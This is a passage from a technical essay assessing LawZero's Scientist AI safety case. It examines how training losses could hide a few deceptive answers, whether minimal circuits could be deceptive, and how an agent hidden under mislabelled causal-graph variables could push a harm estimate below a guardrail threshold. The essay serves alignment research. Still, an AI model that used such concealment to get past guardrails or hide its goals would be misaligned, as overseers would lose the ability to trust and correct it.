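Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, mainly reply that its training objective has only one optimum. They require a training loss J that is zero if the network gives the posterior probability for every question, and positive otherwise. Zero loss determines every answer, so the network could not steer anyone by selecting among answers. Even if it contained an agent, the agent would have to answer every question correctly.

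The first of two exceptions is a question with impossible conditions, such as that it both rained and did not rain. The folding routine would divide zero by zero, and any answer would satisfy the objective. Developers can reject such questions.

The other is a forecast that affects its own accuracy. Suppose publishing a 5% forecast for a bank's failure leaves the chance at 5%, while publishing a 90% forecast starts a run on the bank and makes the chance 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so an agent could choose between them. Bengio and colleagues remove this choice from the network by treating publication as an intervention from outside. The network estimates the chance of failure if the system publishes 5% and the chance if it publishes 90%. Each question has one correct answer. Separate code, which people can inspect, then chooses what to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues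 say that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is an open problem.

The argument from a unique optimum is sound, but it applies only to a network with zero loss. The minimal-circuit question is about the smallest circuit that reaches a required level of performance, and for a task this large, any achievable level is less than perfect. With 300 statements there are about 10^145 questions, so a training run with 10^15 of them would cover one in 10^130. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that neither a randomly initialised network nor the training target has coherent goals, so any danger has to arise in between, which is where training stops for every network that people can actually build.

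### What an average can hide

The training loss is an average over questions, so a few very bad answers may barely change it. Suppose the network is trained on the 23 billion questions equally, and on 1,000 of them it gives harm a probability of 1% when the posterior gives it 99%. Each of these answers adds about 6.5 bits of loss, but the average rises by only 0.0000003 bits. An honest network that makes a small error on every question, answering 50.5% when it should answer 50%, raises the average about 250 times as much, and so scores worse than the network with 1,000 dangerous answers.

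Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring that questions about safety get a minimum share of the training weight. If a million such questions share 10% of the weight, 1,000 false answers among them add about 0.00065 bits to the loss, nine times as much as the honest network's small errors. But ordinary language allows an enormous number of questions about safety. If a trillion of them share the same 10%, those 1,000 false answers add less than a billionth of a bit.

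They also define a confident error in terms of a tolerance ρ. If ρ is 10%, the network makes a confident error when it gives a probability below 5% and the posterior gives one above 10%, or when it gives one above 95% and the posterior gives one below 90%. They prove that such errors become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof is short, because the two probabilities must differ by more than ρ/2 for a confident error to occur, and they assume that differences of any fixed size become rare on the questions people ask after training.

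That assumption is the main uncertainty. Developers can keep generating synthetic questions, so training is limited by computation rather than data. But the network must still generalise to questions outside its training set, and a deceptive model would misbehave specifically on questions that differ recognisably from those in training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the network may still answer some rare questions overconfidently.

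### LawZero's safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, tries to close this gap by arguing that, although a dangerous network could exist, training is very unlikely to produce one.

The argument begins with a condition called consequence invariance, under which nothing in training may reward or select a network because of what its answers would bring about in the world. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real outcomes and choosing between saved versions of a network by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The network may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

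The formal version uses symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast of a step to the right becomes the true probability of that step, within limits of 25% and 75%. A network could steer the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. If left and right are swapped throughout the future, an invariant network's forecasts must swap as well, so a forecast of 75% at position 3 requires a forecast of 25% at position −3. The network steering to 10 forecasts 75% at both positions, so it fails the test. However, the paper acknowledges that a network steering the marker to 0 passes, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

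The paper applies this condition to training, not to the finished network, which may break the symmetry through ordinary errors. At each step, training must treat a network and its swapped version alike. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to test. Ordinary gradient descent may well not meet it exactly, because a complicated swap can turn a function that a small network can compute into one that needs a much larger network.

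A guardrail then determines whether the system releases the answer. The network estimates the probability p of a specified harm H with the answer released and with it withheld. The system withholds the answer if release would raise the estimated log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. In LawZero's example, the question is whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The network estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

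The paper defines a network as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, over the whole period of use. The probabilities in this test come from the posterior, which is why the theorem is weak against malign hypotheses.

The theorem sorts networks into bands with nearly equal training loss and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random.
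- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band.

At every step of training,

probability that the network is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. The dangerous share of each band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so after training it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it has the same limit. If R_shell is 10^−12 and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is 10^12, the limit is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

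The paper does not calculate either quantity for a real network. It argues that C_bad should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous networks, so any concentration on them would be accidental. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

A simpler result in an appendix needs neither quantity. With unlimited computation, the network approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. The result separately assumes that using the posterior itself stays within A_safe, which a limit on each answer does not ensure. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become a risk of about 2%.

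### Counting dangerous networks

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make all of them. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

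The paper also gives a geometric version. Its simplest form treats a network's errors as a random direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose 10,000 out of a million questions matter for some harm. On average, those 10,000 account for 1% of the total squared error. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 2% or more is at most about 10^−850.

These numbers assume that errors vary independently, although the theorem does not. But an agent's errors would have a common cause. A single mechanism that lowers the estimate of harm whenever this helps a plan could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. And if one false judgement is enough, as with the machine that is unsafe to switch on, the chatbot calculation gives a probability of 1% instead of one in 10^20,000. The paper mostly avoids such cases by considering harms that need many errors or very large errors.

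A better estimate would compare how many bits it takes to specify each network. Mingard and colleagues found that random weights favour functions with short descriptions in small networks. If that holds here, and a deceptive network takes 100 more bits to specify than an honest one with the same loss, roughly one network in 2^100 is deceptive, no matter how many errors its mechanism coordinates. But if the deceptive network takes ten fewer bits, deceptive networks outnumber honest ones by about 1,000 to 1. R_shell therefore depends on the same comparison of lengths as the argument about malign hypotheses, and the theorem assumes a favourable result. Bengio and colleagues note a related weakness, which is that their estimate can break down if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where large changes to a network barely affect its score.

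Counting helps least with small circuits. A million yes-or-no questions allow 2^1,000,000 patterns of answers, but there are at most 2^24,000 circuits with 24 inputs and 1,000 gates. Such a circuit has to use the same gates for many questions, so its errors can't vary independently. If only one circuit of the smallest size reaches the required loss, the dangerous share of the smallest circuits is either 0 or 1, and we can't determine which by arguing that dangerous circuits are rare.

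The safety case does not exclude a deceptive minimal circuit, because its theorem only limits how often training produces a dangerous network. The informal ban on rewarding consequences in the world doesn't cover a penalty on circuit size. If deceptive circuits happened to be smaller than honest ones with the same loss, this penalty would favour them and C_bad would be large. If Christiano's removal argument holds and deception takes extra gates, the penalty would have the opposite effect.

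Bengio and colleagues rely on explanations and the training penalty to deal with an agent hidden in the network, but they acknowledge that some of what the network represents may never appear in the explanations. Training does penalise such an agent, but the example with 1,000 false answers shows that this penalty can be smaller than the one an honest network receives for rounding.

The paper proposes testing the assumption about rarity by training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it. The 20-statement task would suit a first experiment, since a computer can work out every correct answer. Networks that small would be very unlikely to contain agents, but the experiment could measure whether the errors of networks with equal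 loss are independent or tend to occur together.

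## Causal graphs and probabilistic programs as formats for theories

A restricted theory format allows only hypotheses written in a particular language, whereas a penalty on computation keeps every program as a hypothesis and changes only its weight. The two main candidates are causal graphs, which Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to use, and probabilistic programs. These formats differ greatly in how much computation a short theory can contain.

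### The same theory in both formats

A causal graph consists of variables, arrows that run from direct causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point. The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of one entry from each table:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(X_d | direct causes of X_d)

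Here is the earlier example of rain and a wet road written as a causal graph, with skidding added:

| Variable | Direct cause | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| It rained | none | 20% |
| The road is wet | rain | 90% after rain, 10% otherwise |
| A car skids | wet road | 5% if wet, 1% if dry |

The chance of rain, a wet road and a skid together is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.9%.

The direction of the arrows matters when somebody intervenes. A graph in which the wet road causes the rain can fit observations as well as one in which rain wets the road, with a 26% chance of a wet road and a 69% chance of rain if it is wet. But if somebody hoses the road, the chance of rain stays at 20% in the original graph and rises to 69% in the reversed one. A guardrail that evaluates actions therefore needs a graph whose arrows point the right way.

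A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also make random choices and condition on data. The same theory becomes:

```
rain = flip(0.2)
wet  = flip(0.9 if rain else 0.1)
skid = flip(0.05 if wet else 0.01)
observe(skid)
return rain
```

The first line makes `rain` true with probability 20%, and `observe` discards every run in which no car skids. Out of a million runs, about 20,400 include a skid, and it rained in about 9,200 of those, so the probability of rain given a skid is about 45%. In general, a run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, and conditioning rescales the probabilities of the runs that fit the data so that they add up to 1.

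Programs can also do things that no finite graph can. This one gives the length of a dry spell:

```
days = 1
while flip(0.7):
    days = days + 1
return days
```

The spell has no maximum length, so a finite graph with one yes-or-no variable per day can't give the exact length of every possible spell. A graph covering the first 30 days would give the exact length of all but about one spell in 44,000.

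### How much computation a graph can hold

A computer generates one possible world from a graph by visiting each variable once, after its causes, and making one random choice there, so a graph with 300 variables takes 300 choices. Answering questions about the graph can still take exponential time, but the inference network does that work, not the theory. A universe that takes 10^120 operations to simulate would need a graph too large for anyone to write out.

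Smaller agents can fit in a causal graph, because a yes-or-no variable with two direct causes, whose probability table contains only 0s and 1s, is a logic gate. The 55,004-gate circuit in the example of Christiano's removal argument, which computes an honest prediction, a false one and the decision between them, could therefore be written as a graph with about 55,000 variables. In this respect, a limit on the size of a graph works like a limit on the number of gates.

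Requiring variables to be named statements is meant to close this gap, since "gate 31,207 is on" is not a claim about the world. But the probabilities don't depend on the names. If a designer swaps the labels of two hidden variables and leaves the probability tables unchanged, every prediction about the observed data stays the same. A variable labelled "regional demand for steel" could represent one step of an agent's plan, and no one could detect the mislabelling from the data.

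The bound also depends on the notation the designers allow for graphs. In the Game of Life, each cell's next state depends on nine cells, so the graph is very sparse. But a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps has a billion variables, and a theory that has to list them one by one is so long that its prior is negligible. If the format allows "use this table for every cell at every step", the theory shrinks to a few lines, and a larger grid adds only the bits needed to write a bigger number. Designers can't easily forbid such shorthand, because laws of physics apply everywhere and a theory without it would have to restate them for every object. They would need to limit the total number of copies the shorthand produces instead.

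### How much a programming language can rule out

A general-purpose probabilistic language does not by itself exclude malign hypotheses. Any computable hypothesis can be translated into Python with a fixed number of extra bits, so every malign program in the universal prior has a Python version. Any protection has to come from further limits on what the code may contain.

Banning loops that might run forever does little to limit computation. A loop that repeats a million times always ends, but 20 such loops nested inside one another take 10^120 steps and only about 20 lines of code. Recursion can do the same in equally short code. A function that calls itself twice at each of 400 levels makes more than 10^120 calls. Bounding the computation requires a limit on total steps, which is the hard time limit discussed earlier and is just as difficult to set.

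*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier systems that learned theories in small special-purpose languages that cannot express every computation. Those systems did well on benchmarks that their creators had designed together with the language. A system meant to answer questions about anything would need a broader language.

### A short program that is hard to predict

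A person can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will do. This one chooses an action by looking eight moves ahead:

```
def best_score(state, moves_left):
    if moves_left == 0:
        return score(state)
    return max(best_score(after(state, a), moves_left - 1)
               for a in actions(state))

def choose(state):
    return max(actions(state),
               key=lambda a: best_score(after(state, a), 7))
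```

The code tries every sequence of eight actions and picks the first action of the sequence that ends with the highest score. With 20 actions available at each move, there are 25.6 billion sequences, so nobody could work out the choice by reading the code. A small change in the scoring rule might also lead to a different choice.

Adding a planner like this to a theory takes very little code. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, lists the five functions that a program modelling a game must supply: the starting state, the legal actions, the result of an action, a test for whether the game is over, and the final scores. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard search method can then play the game with no training. So a readable model of a market or a battlefield, written in this form,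 needs only about ten more lines of code to contain an agent. Designers can't simply ban planners, because a theory that predicts a chess player may need one.

Anyone reading this planner can at least see its objective in `score`, even if they can't foresee how the program will pursue it. With a simulated universe such as the Game of Life, which also takes only a few lines of Python, a reader can check every line without learning whether any inhabitants will evolve or what they will want. The malign hypotheses that Christiano and Xu described also simulate universes, so readable code helps least against the hypotheses that prompted the search for defences.

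### The case for short, sparse theories

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI's theories to be interpretable because they would be selected in much the same way as theories in human science. The prior and the limits of the inference network should together favour many simple mechanisms, each with few direct causes, over one complex mechanism. Scientists' theories, written in mathematics and ordinary language, already explain a great deal of data.

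They concede that the answers will often stay opaque. A physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still judges by intuition where a splash will land, and may be unable to explain the judgement. Only the theory has to be readable, and a user should be able to ask for more detail about any part of an explanation.

This is a reasonable expectation about theories of familiar things, but a short, sparse theory can still be hard to read. The Game of Life is short and sparse, and the planner above is short. The shortest version of a program is often the hardest to follow because it leaves out explanatory names and comments, and a prior that counts every character favours such versions. The better argument for Scientist AI is that its theories are finite graphs of statements, which limits computation however readable they are. This argument holds only if the limit also applies to the computation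 inside each variable's mechanism.

### A trained network inside a theory

Bengio and colleagues allow that a mechanism may be a complex numerical formula, and that in principle a theory could even specify the parameters of a trained machine-learning predictor. They call this a last resort, because such a theory would not be compact and the prior would give more weight to any shorter theory that explained the data equally well.

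How often the system uses the last resort depends on the amount of data. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each adds 16 million bits to a theory's length. If it predicts better than the best readable mechanism by a tenth of a bit per observation, the improvement offsets the added length after 160 million observations. Far more data than that exists for images, speech and written text. People have also found no compact theory in these fields that predicts as well as a network, and text is the field where modelling people who have aims helps prediction most.

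Experience with programs suggests that the exception would be hard to do without. According to *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), code alone often fails to cover everything that happens in an environment, and earlier projects combined it with other techniques. The programs that Piriyakulkij and colleagues learned for video games rely on a separate object detector to turn each image into a list of objects, and the researchers had to adjust the detector by hand for each game.

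Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a theory of a neural network can only be a vast catalogue of its connection weights, which can only be used by running the network. He compares the network to a multiplier that looks up its answers in a table of unknown origin. If the multiplier passes 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 cases. Worden goes too far, since training favours simple functions, which makes success on varied tests some evidence about untested cases. But it is poor evidence about a deceptive model, which would pass the tests for its own reasons.

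The format itself offers no protection inside such a variable. The prior favours the shortest network that predicts well enough, so the question of whether the smallest solution to a task can be deceptive also arises for each such network. A fixed network without loops still can't simulate a universe, but it could contain a compact agent.

The restriction's only remaining benefit is that people can see where the embedded network is. Suppose a theory uses a network to estimate the chance that a new alloy will crack, and a crack causes an accident half the time. If the right estimate is 20% and the network gives 0.1%, the estimated chance of an accident falls from 10% to 0.05%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the action. But the graph shows that the accident estimate depends on that one variable, so engineers could test the alloy or set the guardrail to block any action whose safety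 depends on an embedded network. If the variable were "what this person will write next", the network would need to model a whole person, and there would be no comparable test.

### Learning causal graphs from data

Most algorithms that learn causal graphs from data return a single graph. Scientist AI's world model would have to learn a posterior over graphs, which is harder because every possible graph needs a weight. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis, Bengio and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to sample graphs in proportion to their posterior weights. The network starts with no arrows and repeatedly either adds one or stops, and a filter blocks any arrow that would create a cycle. The training target for each finished graph is its prior probability times the probability it gives the data.

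Deleu and colleagues tested the network on problems with five variables, where the 29,281 possible graphs are few enough to compute the exact posterior. On 20 such problems with 100 observations each, the network's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched the exact ones. On simulated data with 20 variables, it did about as well as the best existing methods or better. They also tested it with 50 variables.

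The network did worse on a real dataset of 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which biologists had proposed a graph with 17 arrows. One measure of success is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen arrow from that graph a higher probability than a randomly chosen arrow that isn't in it. Guessing would score 50%, the network scored 54%, and six other methods scored between 48% and 55%. The graphs the network sampled differed from the biologists' graph by about 23 arrows on average, while a graph with no arrows would differ by only 17. Deleu and colleagues warn that the biologists' graph may be incomplete.

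Data from experiments in which biologists had disturbed particular proteins helped considerably. With 5,400 measurements, some from such experiments, the network scored 70%, while the exact posterior scored 82%. This gap comes from approximation, and it appeared with only 11 variables. The method also assumes that the data include every variable, and Deleu and colleagues left hidden variables to future work. Scientist AI would have to infer hidden variables, such as whether a written claim is true.

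### Learning programs from rules and play

Language models have made programs much easier to write, and when the rules are available in words, the programs can be exact. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn written rules into code for three small simulated worlds, such as a queue of hospital patients. The programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps without a mistake, whereas a language model that predicted one step at a time got no run entirely right. Small errors build up quickly in such runs, so a predictor that is right 95% of the time at each step gets all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. In situations far outside the usual range, the programs were always right, while a neural network trained on 10,000 examples was always wrong.

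That comparison favours the programs, because their writer had the rules while the network had only examples. A program can also be "verified" without being exactly right. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weaker language model to write the programs, all of them passed the checks but none was exactly right.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and five recorded matches of each. It wrote correct programs for the five games without hidden information. For four of the other five, its programs predicted 98% to 100% of new moves correctly. For gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, accuracy reached only 75% after 500 calls to the model. In nine of the ten games, a standard planner using the programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when it chose moves directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind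 current models, so gin rummy may no longer be a serious obstacle.

Learning from observation alone requires much longer programs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used less than a minute of play to learn models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the latter, the player has to get past ladders and skulls to reach a key. Their system writes hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, and multiplies their predictions together with learned weights. A planner then uses the resulting model to play. They compare this approach with a neural network that learned by trial and error.

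| Game | Programs, after at most 3,000 steps of play | Network, after 100,000 steps | Network, after 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (from −21 to 21) | −12.3 | −21.0 | 17.0 |
| Pong with three balls and three opponents | −13.7 | −18.7 | 1.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The programs did better than the network with little data, but the network did much better at Pong once it had enough. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the programs predicted the whole next state correctly for only 31% of random frames, compared with 10% for an earlier system that wrote a single program.

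The more accurate model is harder to read. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. The earlier system's had fewer than 100, but it let the player fly. Each small program in the longer model is easy to read, but a prediction depends on the product of many of them. If one old video game takes 4,000 lines, a theory of a city would be far too long for anyone to read in full. Each model also covers only one environment, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) weighs this limitation against the ease of checking code.

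### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Aguilar Martín shows that a readable program can pass every test and still contain an error. The program modelled a small board game but lacked one rule, which decides the winner by the pieces left when the game reaches its maximum length. That rule settles 2.5% of games between random players and about half of those between competent ones. The program passed a test on random games with 100% accuracy, and it was correct on more than 98% of the positions its planner examined. Yet over 4,800 games the planner scored 40.4%, against 49.5% for a planner with the complete rules.

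If a rule matters in a share r of random games, the chance that N games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

When r is 2.5%, a sample of five games will miss the rule 88% of the time, and a sample of 100 games will miss it 8% of the time. If a program misbehaves in only one situation in a million, a thousand random tests will miss the misbehaviour 99.9% of the time. The fault here was an accidental omission, whereas an agent would choose when to misbehave.

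More examples did not solve the problem, even when they showed the missing rule in action. The GPT-5.4 models that Aguilar Martín tested translated the rules they were given into code but did not infer new ones. Better-chosen tests helped with a second faulty program, which misjudged hidden information. It passed 8,156 checks drawn from random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player revealed the fault. An automatic search through the game's possible states also revealed it after only 17 states, although such searches can take exponentially long in larger games.

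Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write short programs that predict people's choices in three psychological tasks, with 386 to 1,358 participants each. On a standard score that combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters, the programs scored better than psychologists' models on all three tasks. But the search needed a filter to reject programs that copied the choice they were supposed to predict or looked up later results. The filter changes the later data and checks that the earlier predictions stay the same. People can test what a program depends on in this way without understanding its code, but they must first know which dependence to look for.

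Programs can predict people's behaviour well, even compared with neural networks. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that fit 129,087 choices by 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. The search rewarded programs for accuracy and for being easy to understand, and the best ones fitted the choices better than the baselines, which included a recurrent neural network. However, the domain is very small, with only three possible moves.

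The simplest of the best programs for human players tracked the opponent's likely next move. In a survival game in *One Life to Learn* (2025), a learned program predicted that a zombie would chase the player, although nobody had labelled the behaviour as chasing. In both cases, the readable theory came to include a description of an agent because it improved the predictions.

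## Modelled agents as named variables

The third kind of defence lets a theory contain agents, but requires it to represent each one with explicit, labelled variables. When the data include a piece of text, the theory records that a particular person wrote it and keeps a separate, unobserved variable for whether the claim is true. It also has variables for the writer's beliefs and goals. The writer can then affect a prediction only through acts that the theory attributes to them, such as publishing the claim.

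### Recording a claim without accepting it

Scientist AI already includes part of this proposal, called contextualization. Before training, software would convert every source into two kinds of statement. Factual statements cover direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven results. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which is a record that a named source made a claim at a certain time and place. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works even for "Hello!", because although the greeting is neither true nor false, it is true that somebody said it. They specify what the conversion must achieve but don't yet give an algorithm.

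In many fields, almost all the data would be communication acts, so the network might never learn to judge whether claims in those fields are true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever somebody claims x, the system's explanation of the claim must include the variable "x is true". The network then has to estimate the probability of x repeatedly during training, without being given the answer.

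Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of text saying the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat the claim. With contextualized data, each copy of the claim is evidence about the people who post it, and need not make a flat Earth any more probable.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) leave the system to discover the other causes of a claim, such as its writer's intentions. With named agent variables, any theory that explains a text must also give its writer some beliefs and goals.

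### Inferring a goal from acts

The standard way to estimate such variables is inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces it to work by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009 onwards. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what somebody did and works out which goals would make it likely:

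P(goal | acts) ∝ P(goal) × P(act₁ | goal) × … × P(act_T | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the sum over all possible goals gives a probability. If the agent may be mistaken about the world, the formula applies to goals and beliefs together, and the probability of each act depends on both.

The formula also needs a rule for how agents choose. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability of an act is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of the best plan that starts with that act, and a higher β means a more efficient agent. Suppose a walker reaches a fork where the left path takes 10 minutes to the café and 14 to the library, and the right path takes 14 minutes to the café and 10 to the library. If β is 0.5 per minute, a walker heading for the café goes left 88% of the time. If both destinations were equally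 likely beforehand, one left turn makes the café 88% likely, and a second left turn at a fork with the same times would raise this to 98%.

It is hard to tell from a single act which goals and beliefs led to it. Somebody who walks past a café to a kiosk may prefer the kiosk, or may think the café is closed. Past habits help, because a regular customer who suddenly stops coming has probably heard something about the café.

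### A claim about a drug

Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, and somebody writes that it works. Honest writers make this claim with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Promoters always make it. Half of writers are promoters.

If the drug works, the probability of the claim is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. Bayes' rule then gives

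P(drug works | claim) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55) ≈ 0.43

A theory that took every writer for honest would give 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The same calculation also estimates the writer's goal:

| After reading the claim | Drug works | Drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Writer is honest | 20% | 5% |
| Writer is a promoter | 22% | 52% |

The chance that the writer is a promoter has risen from 50% to about 75%. If the writer had already recommended three other drugs, each with the same 30% chance of working, the chance that the writer is a promoter would have been 96% before the new claim. The new claim would then raise the chance that the drug works only from 30% to 31%.

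Keeping all four possibilities is important. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of inverse planning that in practice selects only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. Keeping only the most probable cell of this table would mean concluding that a promoter is lying and ignoring the 43% chance that the drug works.

The promoter's goal passes the test for a harmless agent. If somebody bribed an honest writer to become a promoter, the theory would predict more favourable claims and perhaps more sales, but the drug's chance of working would stay at 30%. Even if the theory assigns probability 1 to the writer being honest, a single claim can raise the forecast only to 79%. An agent that directly chooses a program's output has no such limit and could make the forecast 99.9%.

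But separating claims from truth is not enough if the theory has the wrong causes. Suppose ten writers all recommend the drug. If the theory gives each writer an independent 50% chance of being a promoter, the drug's probability rises to 99%. If it instead gives a 50% chance that one company hired all ten as promoters and a 50% chance that all ten are honest, the probability rises only to 37%. The flood of flat-Earth text is therefore harmless only if the theory includes whatever makes people repeat one another.

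### Experiments with explicit beliefs and goals

Language models can now write the theories that inverse planning needs. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a description and pictures of a scene. The model wrote a formal account of the objects, the possible actions, and the goals and beliefs the agent might have. A separate program then did the inverse planning. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for lunch, and the system has to infer which food truck the student wants and where the student thinks the trucks are.

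The system's answers matched people's judgements better than those of much larger models, including OpenAI's o3, though those models are now old. The match was significantly worse when the language model wrote the same formal account but answered the questions itself instead of using the separate inference program. Ying and colleagues used human judgements as the standard because such questions have no agreed right answer. A good match shows that the system reasons about other people as we do, but it doesn't show that the system has found what an agent really believes.

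In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians whose beliefs they knew. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, and some wrongly believe that a few of the places are closed. A neural network sees a pedestrian's earlier walks and the start of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs as explicit numbers, and must predict the destination from only those numbers and the current path. Doering and colleagues compared it with a network that had the same training but could predict directly from its own internal summary of the earlier walks.

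They tested both on combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training:

| Destination predicted correctly after the whole walk | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Must use the explicit variables | 51.9% | 55.9% |
| Same training, but free to bypass them | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Inverse planning with a built-in model of how pedestrians move | 94.4% | 94.2% |

Forcing predictions through named variables did not make them worse here, and seems to have helped. The variables also had roughly the right effects. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a hand-written preference for another activity, the probability of destinations suited to that activity rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When they marked the pedestrian's destination as closed, the probability of that destination fell, but the probability of similar places did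 not consistently rise.

The belief variables were much less accurate than these results suggest. They were right 76% of the time, but mostly because most places are open. The network scored only 33% at finding the false beliefs, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Its score had reached 40% early in training, then fell as training concentrated on destinations. Removing the belief variables changed the accuracy of its destination forecasts by less than one percentage point.

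This result suggests that training for accurate predictions may not keep variables matched to their labels. The network was given the correct beliefs as training examples, which no collection of real human text could supply, yet the variable labelled "belief" was still a poor guide to beliefs.

### Agents under other labels

The data alone can't show that a label is right, because swapping the labels of two hidden variables leaves every prediction about the data unchanged. An agent might also have no variable of its own. Suppose the real chance that some action causes harm is 20%. A theory contains ten variables with labels such as "the valve was serviced in March", and each lowers the log-odds of harm by 0.3 when this suits the agent's plan. Together they reduce the estimate to 1.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the action. Removing one of the ten raises the estimate only to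 1.7%. Removing all ten would restore it to 20%, but in a theory with 300 variables there are about 10^18 sets of ten to try.

Such an agent might still be detectable. The ten variables can change together when the plan requires it only if the graph has arrows between them or a common cause. Any engineer who came across an arrow from "this action is awaiting approval" to "the valve was serviced in March" would find it odd. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly claim only that explicit causal reasoning should make goals harder to hide and easier to discover.

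Bengio and colleagues give a further reason to expect accurate labels. The words "the drug works" name the same variable wherever the claim appears, so that variable has to fit trial results, paraphrases, translations and contradictions by many people. A variable that actually stood for something else would fit some of this evidence badly, or would take extra bits to describe. They suggest testing for such variables with pairs of questions that differ only in form, such as a question and its translation.

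### Agents that expect to be modelled

Inverse planning assumes that people act to reach their goals, not to mislead whoever is inferring those goals. Doering and colleagues state this assumption and note that adversarial behaviour would break the link between a pedestrian's route and destination.

A promoter who expects readers to check past reviews could publish one unfavourable review of a drug that doesn't matter. In the drug example, the theory assumes that promoters always recommend, so a single unfavourable review rules out the possibility that the writer is a promoter. The writer's next recommendation then raises a drug's probability to 79%. If the theory instead correctly assumes that half of all writers are patient promoters, who copy honest writers until an important drug comes along, and that the rest are honest, then earlier reviews provide no evidence about which kind the writer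 is. After a recommendation, the theory gives the important drug a probability of 43%.

Promoters could plan for readers who expect patience, and so on. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, point out that a single Bayesian network can't cover every depth of such reasoning because it has a fixed number of variables. They instead propose a small programming language, with commands such as "knows" and "wants", for writing a new model of each situation. A theory format could adopt such a language, but any limit on depth would leave out agents who think one level further. Even an agent who outwits the theory this way acts only through its claims, so in the drug example one claim can't push the forecast past 79%.

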